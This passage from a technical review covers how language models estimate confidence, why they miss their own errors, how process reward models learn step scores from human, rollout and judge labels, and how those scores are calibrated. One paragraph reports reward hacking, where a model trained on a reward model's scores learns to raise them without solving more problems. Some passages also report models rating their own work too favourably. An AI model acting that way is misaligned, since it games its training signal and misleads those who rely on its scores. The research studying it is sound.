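| MMLU | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| NQ-Open | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

FineCE ranks better and is better calibrated than Multi-Step on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Multi-Step, which has no training and asks the model whether each step is correct, while FineCE is meant to predict the final answer. The AIME results also depend on very few correct answers: Qwen2.5-7B solved only four of the 30 problems before training and six after.

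The advantage is smaller at particular points in a trace. On GSM8K, FineCE's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.67 after the first paragraph and 0.65 after the next-to-last, compared with 0.65 and 0.64 for Multi-Step. Surprisingly, FineCE's AUROC didn't improve as the answer neared completion, even though less could still go wrong by then. FineCE's calibration was clearly better at both points.

Training with FineCE also lowered accuracy on GSM8K. In Han and colleagues' own results, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 83.6% to 73.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 72.8% to 61.7%, although they write that FineCE doesn't sacrifice accuracy. Accuracy on the other datasets changed much less.

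Training targets from one model don't always work for another. When Han and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Qwen2 models on each other's targets, calibration on GSM8K got much worse, probably because the two models differ widely in how many of those problems they can solve. FineCE was also poorly calibrated on open-ended questions, with an ECE of 0.66 against GPT-4's grades.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

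When asked for its confidence, a model might work it out then, retrieve an estimate it formed while answering, or simply report how probable its own words were. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by altering the internal values of models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, as the models rated their answers to trivia questions.

The evidence favours the view that the model estimates its confidence before stating it. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the model's internal values at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. In another, they blocked the position where the model states its confidence from drawing directly on the question and answer. This had no more effect than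 blocking its access to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with roughly 10% for the irrelevant token.

Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the internal values at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence was still slightly worse than the answer's average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

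These experiments concern confidence in short final answers, and most suppressed written reasoning. Magistral Small, a reasoning model, gave broadly similar results, but information about its confidence was spread over many tokens of the trace. A number written after an intermediate step may therefore draw on information that is less localized.

### Does a confident tone mean a confident model?

Words like "clearly" and "hmm, maybe" give an impression of confidence without anyone asking for a number. Gani and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how assertive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with the three internal scores described in the previous section. Across steps, assertiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with token confidence, 0.21 with the hidden-state score and 0.16 with the resampling score. The 0.45 correlation arises partly because token confidence is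 computed from the same words that make a step sound sure or hesitant.

Reasoning training loosened the connection. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, using graduate-level questions from a benchmark called SuperGPQA:

| Model | Assertiveness, before | Assertiveness, after | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after |
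|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Llama and Qwen both sounded far less sure after training, but Llama's token confidence rose and Qwen's fell only slightly. They had apparently learned the hesitant style of their training traces. A "wait" in a trace written in this style is therefore weak evidence that the model is unsure of that step.

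An assertive tone can be just as misleading. DeepSeek-8B's average assertiveness fell only from 0.83 on AIME problems to 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its answers were wrong. Prompting models to express their uncertainty faithfully barely changed how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

### Do models miss their own mistakes?

One argument against letting a model grade its own work is that if it added a discount because it misread the problem, it will probably misread the problem again when checking. It also gave the wrong step a high enough probability to generate it. A different model makes different mistakes and should catch more errors.

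Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error either as part of the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with own error) / (success rate with user's error)

Success means reaching the right answer despite the error. If a model succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is the model's own, the blind spot is 0.65. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix the mistake but didn't start to do so on their own. Tsui attributes this to training data in which replies almost never contain self-corrections. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that earlier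 work on self-correction has not explained why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

This suggests showing a model its own trace as if someone else had written it. That works well for errors that researchers insert, but much less well for errors that models make themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which changing the attribution doesn't provide.

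The broadest comparison of graders covers whole solutions. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and calculated how much a grader would help if a model kept trying until the grader accepted an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Gains were smallest when models graded their own answers, slightly larger within a model family and largest across families. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

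Besides shared blind spots, another possible cause is limited room for improvement. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from grading itself, while a weaker model has more to gain. Lu and colleagues add that some models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a second check by a model like Qwen3 may find few remaining errors.

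In a small comparison in SelfCheck, Miao and colleagues had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check the same GPT-4 solutions. On GSM8K, checks by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while GPT-4's checks of its own solutions lowered it by 0.2. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4's checks added 3.4 points and GPT-3.5's added 1.0, which suggests that an independent grader still has to understand the problem.

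The best evidence on grading single steps comes from Pandit and colleagues, who had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own and one another's solutions. Gemini accepted 93% of its own sound steps and 85% of GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves.

But GPT-5 also caught errors in Gemini's solutions less reliably than errors in its own, so Gemini's mistakes may simply be subtle. All three graders most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. The results therefore show some bias in favour of a model's own sound steps, but they don't clearly show that a model misses errors because they are its own. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

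Pandit and colleagues found that, on most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a grader that approves every step would match the share written correctly, so exceeding that share shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

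## How does a process reward model learn to score steps?

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model retrained to output a score after each step. It learns from solutions with a label on every step, and the source of the labels determines what its scores mean. Human annotators and judge models mostly label whether a step is correct, while rollouts estimate whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from that step. In the best-known comparison, PRMs trained on correctness labels were better at finding errors than those trained on rollout labels.

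### How a score is read off

Most PRMs read a solution with a special marker after each step and produce one score at each marker. Because each score depends only on the text so far, a PRM can score a solution while another model is still writing it, as Li and colleagues note. It can also score every step of a finished solution in a single pass.

One way to get the score is to compare the words "yes" and "no" at the marker, as Yeom and colleagues did for whole answers. In terms of the model's raw outputs, or *logits*, the score is:

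r = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This function, called a softmax, turns the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logit for "yes" is 2 and the logit for "no" is 0, the score is 0.88. The choice of words doesn't matter much. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning models, uses a plus sign and a minus sign instead. Its training uses only the model's predictions at the markers.

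The other way is to replace the part of the model that predicts words with a small output head. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used two linear layers that produce a single number. Gadetsky and colleagues used a small network that produces two logits, followed by a softmax.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the gap between its scores and the labels. The usual measure of that gap is the cross-entropy loss:

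loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. On a step with a negative label, a score of 0.94 gives a loss of 2.81, while a score of 0.10 gives a loss of 0.11. If 70% of the steps that look alike to the model have positive labels, the loss is lowest when the model scores them all 0.7. The same architecture will therefore learn step correctness from one set of labels and prefix success probability from another. The next section covers whether trained scores actually match these frequencies.

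### Human labels

PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, is the best-known set of human step labels. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it met all but the last condition, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Before starting, each annotator had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

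Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions for labelling that ended in a wrong answer but got high scores from their best PRM so far, because a PRM learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. They retrained that PRM as labels came in. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions uniformly at random. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

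They also tested whether step labels were better than labels on whole solutions. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used their largest PRM instead. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, and whether the final answer was correct. The small models trained on step labels did best at choosing among 500 solutions per problem, at every dataset size.

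### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, a model called the *completer* produces N rollouts from that point. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

- A *hard* label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
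- A *soft* label is the share of rollouts that reach it.

With eight rollouts per step, this method produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. It needs no annotators, but it needs problems with known answers and a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts.

Shao and colleagues compared the labels with their own marks on 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels from four rollouts of a 70-billion-parameter model matched their marks 86% of the time, much better than the 61% to 67% agreement that Xie and colleagues later found. However, the problems were easy, and the completer had trained on them. When the researchers removed those questions from its training data, its labels matched the human marks much less closely.

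A PRM trained on these labels also beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing among solutions to MATH problems. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons unrelated to label quality. Their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions were more like the ones the PRM had to judge, whereas PRM800K's solutions came from a version of GPT-4.

### How noisy are eight rollouts?

Suppose the true chance of success after a step is q. The standard error of a soft label from N rollouts is

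√(q(1 − q) / N)

With q = 0.75 and N = 8, the standard error is √(0.1875 / 8), or about 0.15, so the label will often be between 0.6 and 0.9. All eight rollouts succeed about 10% of the time, giving a label of 1, and four or fewer succeed about 11% of the time, giving a label of 0.5 or lower. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

This kind of noise is tolerable in a large dataset, because errors in both directions tend to cancel out across similar steps. Hard labels have a different problem. The chance that a step gets a positive label is

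1 − (1 − q)^N

Step 3 of the pencil problem, "36 + 9 = 45", is wrong, but the invented chance of still reaching 27 from there was 0.40. It would get a positive label 87% of the time with four rollouts and 98% of the time with eight. More rollouts therefore make this step's label more likely to be wrong. This fits Shao and colleagues' observation that hard labels became less accurate with more than four rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. A correct step in a very hard problem can instead get a negative label. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in about two cases out of three.

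### Correct steps or promising ones?

Rollouts measure the probability that a prefix leads to the correct answer, not whether a step is correct, and running more of them doesn't change that. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each complete the pencil solution eight times after Step 2 and eight times after Step 3. The strong model usually corrects the mistake, while the weak one can't calculate discounts and never reaches 27.

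| Step | Correct? | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. 25% of 36 is 9 | yes | 8 of 8 succeed | 0 of 8 succeed |
| 3. 36 + 9 = 45 | no | 6 of 8 succeed | 0 of 8 succeed |

The strong model's hard labels mark both steps as correct, and the weak model's hard labels mark both as incorrect. The strong model's soft labels rank the steps in the right order but still give the wrong step 0.75.

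In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in real labels. They used four open models to label 3,400 solutions in which people had already marked the first error, and measured how often each model could solve each question from the start. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from questions the labelling model rarely solved. For a strong mathematics model, labels that put the first error too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake.

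Their remedy is to adjust for the completer's ability. If a share c of rollouts from a step succeed, and the completer solves the whole question a share s of the time, the adjusted label is

min(c / s, 1)

If a completer solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds in three of eight rollouts after a sound step, that step gets a soft label of 0.38, which the adjustment raises to 0.94. Ding and colleagues use adjusted labels only near the first step where every rollout fails, because the error's location is least certain there. They also label steps only on questions that the completer solves fairly often.

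Correctness labels can also be ambiguous. *AutoPRM* (2024) told annotators to mark a step as an error if its reasoning was incorrect or if nobody could reach the right solution without revising it. The second condition partly measures success rather than correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts a step that leads in the wrong direction as long as it is a logical thing to try. A valid step towards a dead end could therefore be marked as an error under *AutoPRM*'s rules but accepted under *VersaPRM*'s.

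### Labels from judges and formal rules

A judge model can label the correctness of steps without people or rollouts, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the model's judgment. *PRO-Step* (2026) checked labels from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on tasks that involve searching for information. People who marked 50 of the same traces agreed with 84% of its step labels. A frontier model also audited the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by *kappa* (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. *PRO-Step* attributes the last figure to a subjective criterion, which was whether the reasoning added new and useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they matter most in mathematics.

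Formal rules can remove the subjectivity from step labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds correct and faulty chains of symbolic reasoning, in which each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion. This makes it possible to know exactly whether a step follows from the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar approach that gets its labels from formal verification tools. These labels measure only correctness, but a PRM trained on them still has to handle ordinary written reasoning, where much of the difficulty is in interpreting the problem.

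### The comparison that changed practice

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen published the most influential comparison of these labels. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets and tested them in two ways. The first test, ProcessBench, is a set of math solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. A PRM has to find that error or report that there is none, and it is scored by the balanced F1 described in the previous section. The second test is best-of-8 selection, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks.

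| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, even though its dataset was the smallest. On best-of-8 it came third and the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts came first, but the differences were small and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Each kind of label did best on the test closest to what it measures. Rollouts predict final answers, which best-of-8 counts, while the error-finding test, ProcessBench, uses human marks of correctness and so favours PRMs that learned from similar marks.

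The fairest comparison is between the judge and Qwen's rollouts, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, which Lightman and colleagues selected for their convincing mistakes, so that selection may explain some of the human labels' 16-point lead over rollouts.

Training on rollouts worked worst on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts beat the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained PRM scored only 19.8, against 44.3 for the other, and recognized 54% of the flawless solutions, against 86%. The completer could have often failed after correct steps, which would have taught the PRM to give those steps low scores.

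Zhang and colleagues then combined the judge's labels with the rollout labels through *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if both put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained. A PRM trained on this data found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally on three million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step only blurs the distinction. They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout for a positive label, and results got worse on both tests as the requirement rose. A stricter requirement gives fewer recoverable mistakes a positive label, but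 it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered hard labels, had an F1 of 73.5. Its best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6% finally beat majority voting. Many later researchers adopted the approach, and Ding and colleagues list several PRMs that use a judge to filter rollout labels.

Ding and colleagues showed that rollouts can do well without a judge. A PRM trained on their adjusted labels, which came from three small models, had an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for one trained on human labels. The untrained model scored 19.9 when prompted as a judge, so the improvement they report from 19.9 to 59.1 includes the effect of training a PRM at all. The lead over human labels came entirely from the two easier sets of problems. On OlympiadBench, their PRM recognized only 48% of flawless solutions, compared with 87% for the one trained on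 human labels, so adjusting for the completer's ability didn't solve the problem of correct steps that lead nowhere.

### Learning without labels on steps

Some PRMs, called *implicit* PRMs, learn from final answers alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from a model trained on outcomes and keeps updating that model as the solver improves. Implicit PRMs take few resources to train but haven't been good at finding errors. Two that Zhang and colleagues tested had an F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench.

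Gadetsky and colleagues went further and trained a PRM without human labels or right answers. Their method uses a language model's own probabilities to locate the first error. For each candidate position, it writes a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the candidate, and then adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to those signs:

S(j) = log p⁻(step j) + the sum of log p⁺(step t) for all t before j

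In the failed pencil trace, suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.95 after each of the first two steps, 0.4 after Step 3 and 0.5 after Step 4. The probability that Step 3 is the first error is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.54. The probability is about 0.05 for each of the first two steps, 0.18 for Step 4, and 0.18 that there is no error.

Scoring each solution separately in this way is a form of judging. The new method scores many solutions together in one long text, so that the marked solutions at the beginning serve as examples for the later ones. A set of marks scores well when the verdicts make each other more plausible. The model also gives a high score to marks that place the error at the same step in every solution, so the researchers had to add a correction for that. They then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with high joint scores.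 After training, the PRM scores one solution at a time, like any other PRM.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, joint scoring raised F1 on every part of ProcessBench:

| Problems | Same model, judging solutions separately | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The average of 48.4 is about the same as Zhang and colleagues got with judge labels and well below what they got with human labels. But on best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1%, matching the 60.0% of a PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels.

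The unsupervised PRM was also harder to exploit. When a model trains on a PRM's scores, it may learn to raise them without solving more problems, a problem called *reward hacking*. In one experiment, training with the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised one ran to the end. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why. The method's obvious weakness is that it has no outside source of truth. If the underlying model consistently treats adding a discount as correct, joint scoring will probably make that error look more plausible.

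### Tying steps to the outcome

An ordinary PRM gives no rule for how its step scores relate to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built such a rule into the model. Their *conditional reward model* predicts h(t), the chance that step t puts the trace in a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the whole trace of T steps is right is then

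S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). Suppose the four steps of the failed pencil trace have h values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.05. The product is 0.36, and the rewards are −0.02, −0.03, −0.92 and −0.05, so nearly all the blame falls on Step 3.

For a trace with a right answer, training raises S(T). For a trace with a wrong answer, it lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the first wrong state occurs at the labelled step. The label is needed because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the error occurred. When the model chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, its accuracy was 56.6% with all the first-error labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data reached 54.6%, and majority voting reached 44.8%.

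The labels came from the Math-Shepherd dataset, so in practice a "wrong state" is a point from which the completer failed every time. The formula also never lets the running product rise. In the repaired pencil trace, the chance of reaching 27 rises from 0.40 to 0.98 when the model corrects itself, but a conditional reward model that lowered the score at Step 3 cannot raise it again.

### Reasoning before scoring

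The PRMs described so far give a verdict immediately. A *generative* PRM first writes a critique and then judges the step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both kinds, one that writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and one that writes a rationale before each verdict. The score can still come from token probabilities, and there can be more than two possible verdicts. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), the PRM writes a rationale and then chooses a grade from A to D, worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the probabilities of the four grades are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the step's score is the weighted average, 0.73.

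Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, showed that this approach needs very few labels. They first tried reasoning models as judges without any training and found them unreliable. Changing a few words in the prompt could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Some models tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others went in circles until they ran out of space. They then trained a PRM, called ThinkPRM, in three stages:

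1. A reasoning model wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K.
2. The researchers kept 1,000 critiques that were reasonably short and whose verdicts all matched the human labels.
3. They fine-tuned reasoning models of several sizes on those critiques.

The 1,000 critiques contain about 8,000 step labels. A conventional PRM built from the same 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 712,000, yet ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on graduate-level science questions and by 4.5 on programming problems. The small number of labels is slightly misleading, because the underlying models had already learned to reason at length and training mainly taught them to apply that ability to checking. The filter checked only the verdicts, so some critiques may have reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

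Written critiques make a PRM's verdicts easier to inspect, and ThinkPRM improves further when given more time to check its work. But each check typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while a conventional PRM scores a whole solution in one pass without generating text. For someone ranking hundreds of solutions to the same problem, that difference may matter more than a few points of F1.

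## Can a process reward score be read as a probability?

In tests, a PRM's unadjusted scores, which lie between 0 and 1, usually overstate how often a model goes on to reach the right answer, especially on hard problems. A score of 0.8 therefore can't be assumed to mean an 80% chance of a right answer. Fitting the scores to measured outcomes can greatly reduce the error, but a fit made for one model or set of problems doesn't always hold for another.

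### A chance of what, and for which model?

A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of such steps are valid, or that 80% of the continuations from such prefixes reach the right answer. Only the second depends on the model that continues the trace. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines success probability under a particular language model and points out that a PRM's input doesn't include which model or sampling method will be used to continue the trace.

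Before the first step, a PRM's only input is the question, so it has to give every model the same score on that question. The six models that Park and colleagues tested solved between 23% and 80% of MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, so no single set of scores can match the success rates of all six.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error of a score into two parts:

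r − q_B = (r − q_A) + (q_A − q_B)

Here r is the PRM's score for a prefix, q_A is the probability that the model that produced the training rollouts (the labelling model) succeeds from that prefix, and q_B is the same probability for the model now solving the problem. Suppose r is 0.80, q_A is 0.75, and q_B is only 0.30 because the solving model is weaker. The score is then 0.50 too high for the solving model. The PRM's own error, r − q_A, accounts for 0.05 of that, and the change of model, q_A − q_B, accounts for the other 0.45. More training data from the labelling model can reduce only the PRM's own error.

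Experiments on problems with images showed both kinds of error. On unseen problems from a source used in training, the PRM's errors centred on zero but varied. They were much larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters continued the traces, the scores were too high on average, whether or not the problems came from a source used in training.

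### Comparing scores with rollouts

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the final PRM from the previous section's Qwen comparison. Each of the six models wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from the end of every step. The researchers took the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true success probability. The table gives the ECE before and after a correction fitted on 500 other MATH problems. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

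| Model | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 3% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
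| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before correction, the errors were mostly overestimates. They were smallest for strong models on MATH500 and largest on AIME, where the scores for R1-Qwen-7B were off by about half the scale.

Part of this gap comes from reading the score as the probability that the model will solve the problem. The Qwen PRM was trained on labels filtered to mark whether steps are correct, so a valid first step in an AIME solution may deserve 0.95 even if the model has only a 14% chance of solving the problem.

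That can't be the whole explanation, because the Math-Shepherd PRM was trained on rollouts and its scores were too high as well. Hard labels can also inflate scores, because a step is labeled positive if even one rollout from it succeeds.

### Why one correction for every score isn't enough

The standard way to correct overconfident scores is *temperature scaling*, which divides the difference between the PRM's two logits by a constant T:

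r = σ((z_good − z_bad) / T)

Raising the temperature T pulls every score towards 0.5 but never past it. If a PRM gives a prefix 0.9 and the true success probability is 0.14, no temperature can lower the score that far.

Two other methods don't have this limit. *Histogram binning* groups similar scores and replaces each with the success rate of its group. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. But both apply the same correction to every prefix with the same raw score. If prefixes scored 0.9 succeed 85% of the time on MATH and 20% of the time on AIME, a correction learned on MATH will leave the AIME scores far too high. Park and colleagues found that these simple methods often helped with weak models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were consistently too high, but typically failed on AIME.

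They therefore fine-tuned the PRM itself, so that the correction could depend on the question and the position of the step. They also replaced its single score with three outputs, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. A 10% quantile is a value that the true probability falls below 10% of the time. For a quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

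- β × (p − r) if the prediction is too low
- (1 − β) × (r − p) if the prediction is too high

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high but only 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. Training therefore pushes the 10% output toward lower predictions. With β = 0.5, the loss is the same for both errors, so training pushes the output toward the median.

Suppose the PRM can't distinguish five prefixes whose success rates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its best predictions for the three quantiles are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An ordinary PRM would give all five prefixes 0.5, which doesn't show how much they vary. A cautious estimate is useful when an overestimate would be harmful, for example in deciding how many traces to sample for a problem.

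Rollout noise also affects the gap between the quantiles. If every prefix had a true success probability of 0.75, the 10% quantile of the success rates measured with eight rollouts per prefix would still be 0.5. A wide gap can therefore result from using few rollouts rather than from real differences between prefixes.

### Low error on problems a model can't solve

The corrected figures in the table are the errors of the median output, and some are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so a scorer that gave nearly every prefix a zero would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the corrected PRM. Knowing that a model almost always fails is useful, but it doesn't help find the rare prefix that will succeed.

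Park and colleagues also report the average calibration error (ACE), which weights every group of scores equally, however few prefixes it contains. After correction, ACE was 0.131 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the correction lowered ECE slightly but raised ACE from 0.098 to 0.123.

R1-Qwen-7B solves more AIME problems, and its Brier score fell from 0.414 to 0.069. If its prefixes succeed 14% of the time on average, always guessing 0.14 would give a Brier score of at most 0.12, and possibly much less. The correction clearly removed most of the optimism, but these figures don't show how well the corrected scores distinguish good prefixes from bad ones on such hard problems.

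### A second attempt with quantiles

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) found much larger errors after correction. It tested the same PRM and six models, using rollout data that Park and colleagues released. Its version of quantile regression left the PRM unchanged and trained only a single layer on the PRM's hidden states. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, ECE fell from 0.770 to 0.433.

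The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The uncorrected errors differ (0.770 against 0.508), so the two groups probably computed the scores differently. Still, an error of 0.433 is too large to treat the scores as probabilities. One plausible reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues also adjusted weights inside the PRM, which gave it more capacity to learn which problems are hard.

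Ma and colleagues also point out that quantiles fitted separately can cross. A model might put the 90% quantile at 0.6 and the 80% quantile at 0.7, which is impossible for a real distribution. Their own method uses *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For single numbers, the solution is a curve that never falls, so the quantiles can't cross, and a user can read off any quantile without retraining.

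On AIME, this method reduced ECE by 52% on average across the six models, compared with 25% for their quantile regression. For R1-Qwen-7B, however, it lowered ECE only to 0.423. Ma and colleagues note that calibration can't fix a PRM that ranks prefixes badly. With a different PRM, ReasonEval-7B, their method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

ReasonEval also shows that better-calibrated scores aren't always better for selecting solutions. Park and colleagues found its raw scores fairly well calibrated, but when it chose among 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 62.8%, lower than the 75.6% for a single random solution. The Qwen PRM, whose raw scores were poorly calibrated, reached 86.4%.

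### Learning how reliable a score is

Quantiles describe how much success varies among prefixes that look alike to the PRM. BetaPRM, the model from Li and colleagues that predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ, describes its uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The distribution's two parameters are

α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ

The mean is the usual PRM score, and a small additional output predicts the concentration κ. By the formula in the first section, a distribution with a mean of 0.8 has a standard deviation of about 0.18 when κ is 4 and about 0.06 when κ is 40.

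Nobody labels the concentration, so the model has to learn it from rollout counts. An ordinary PRM treats 13 successes in 16 rollouts as a target of 0.81. BetaPRM instead learns to give a high probability to the count itself. The probability of K successes in N rollouts is

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function. This is called a *Beta-Binomial* likelihood. It allows for both the chance variation in rollouts and the PRM's uncertainty about the underlying success probability. For a predicted mean of 0.8, the formula gives these probabilities:

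| Observed rollouts | Concentration 4 | Concentration 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 succeed | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 8 of 16 succeed | 0.034 | 0.013 |

A high concentration κ lowers the training loss when the predicted mean is about right and raises it when the mean is wrong, so over many examples the model should learn to raise κ on the kinds of prefix it predicts well.

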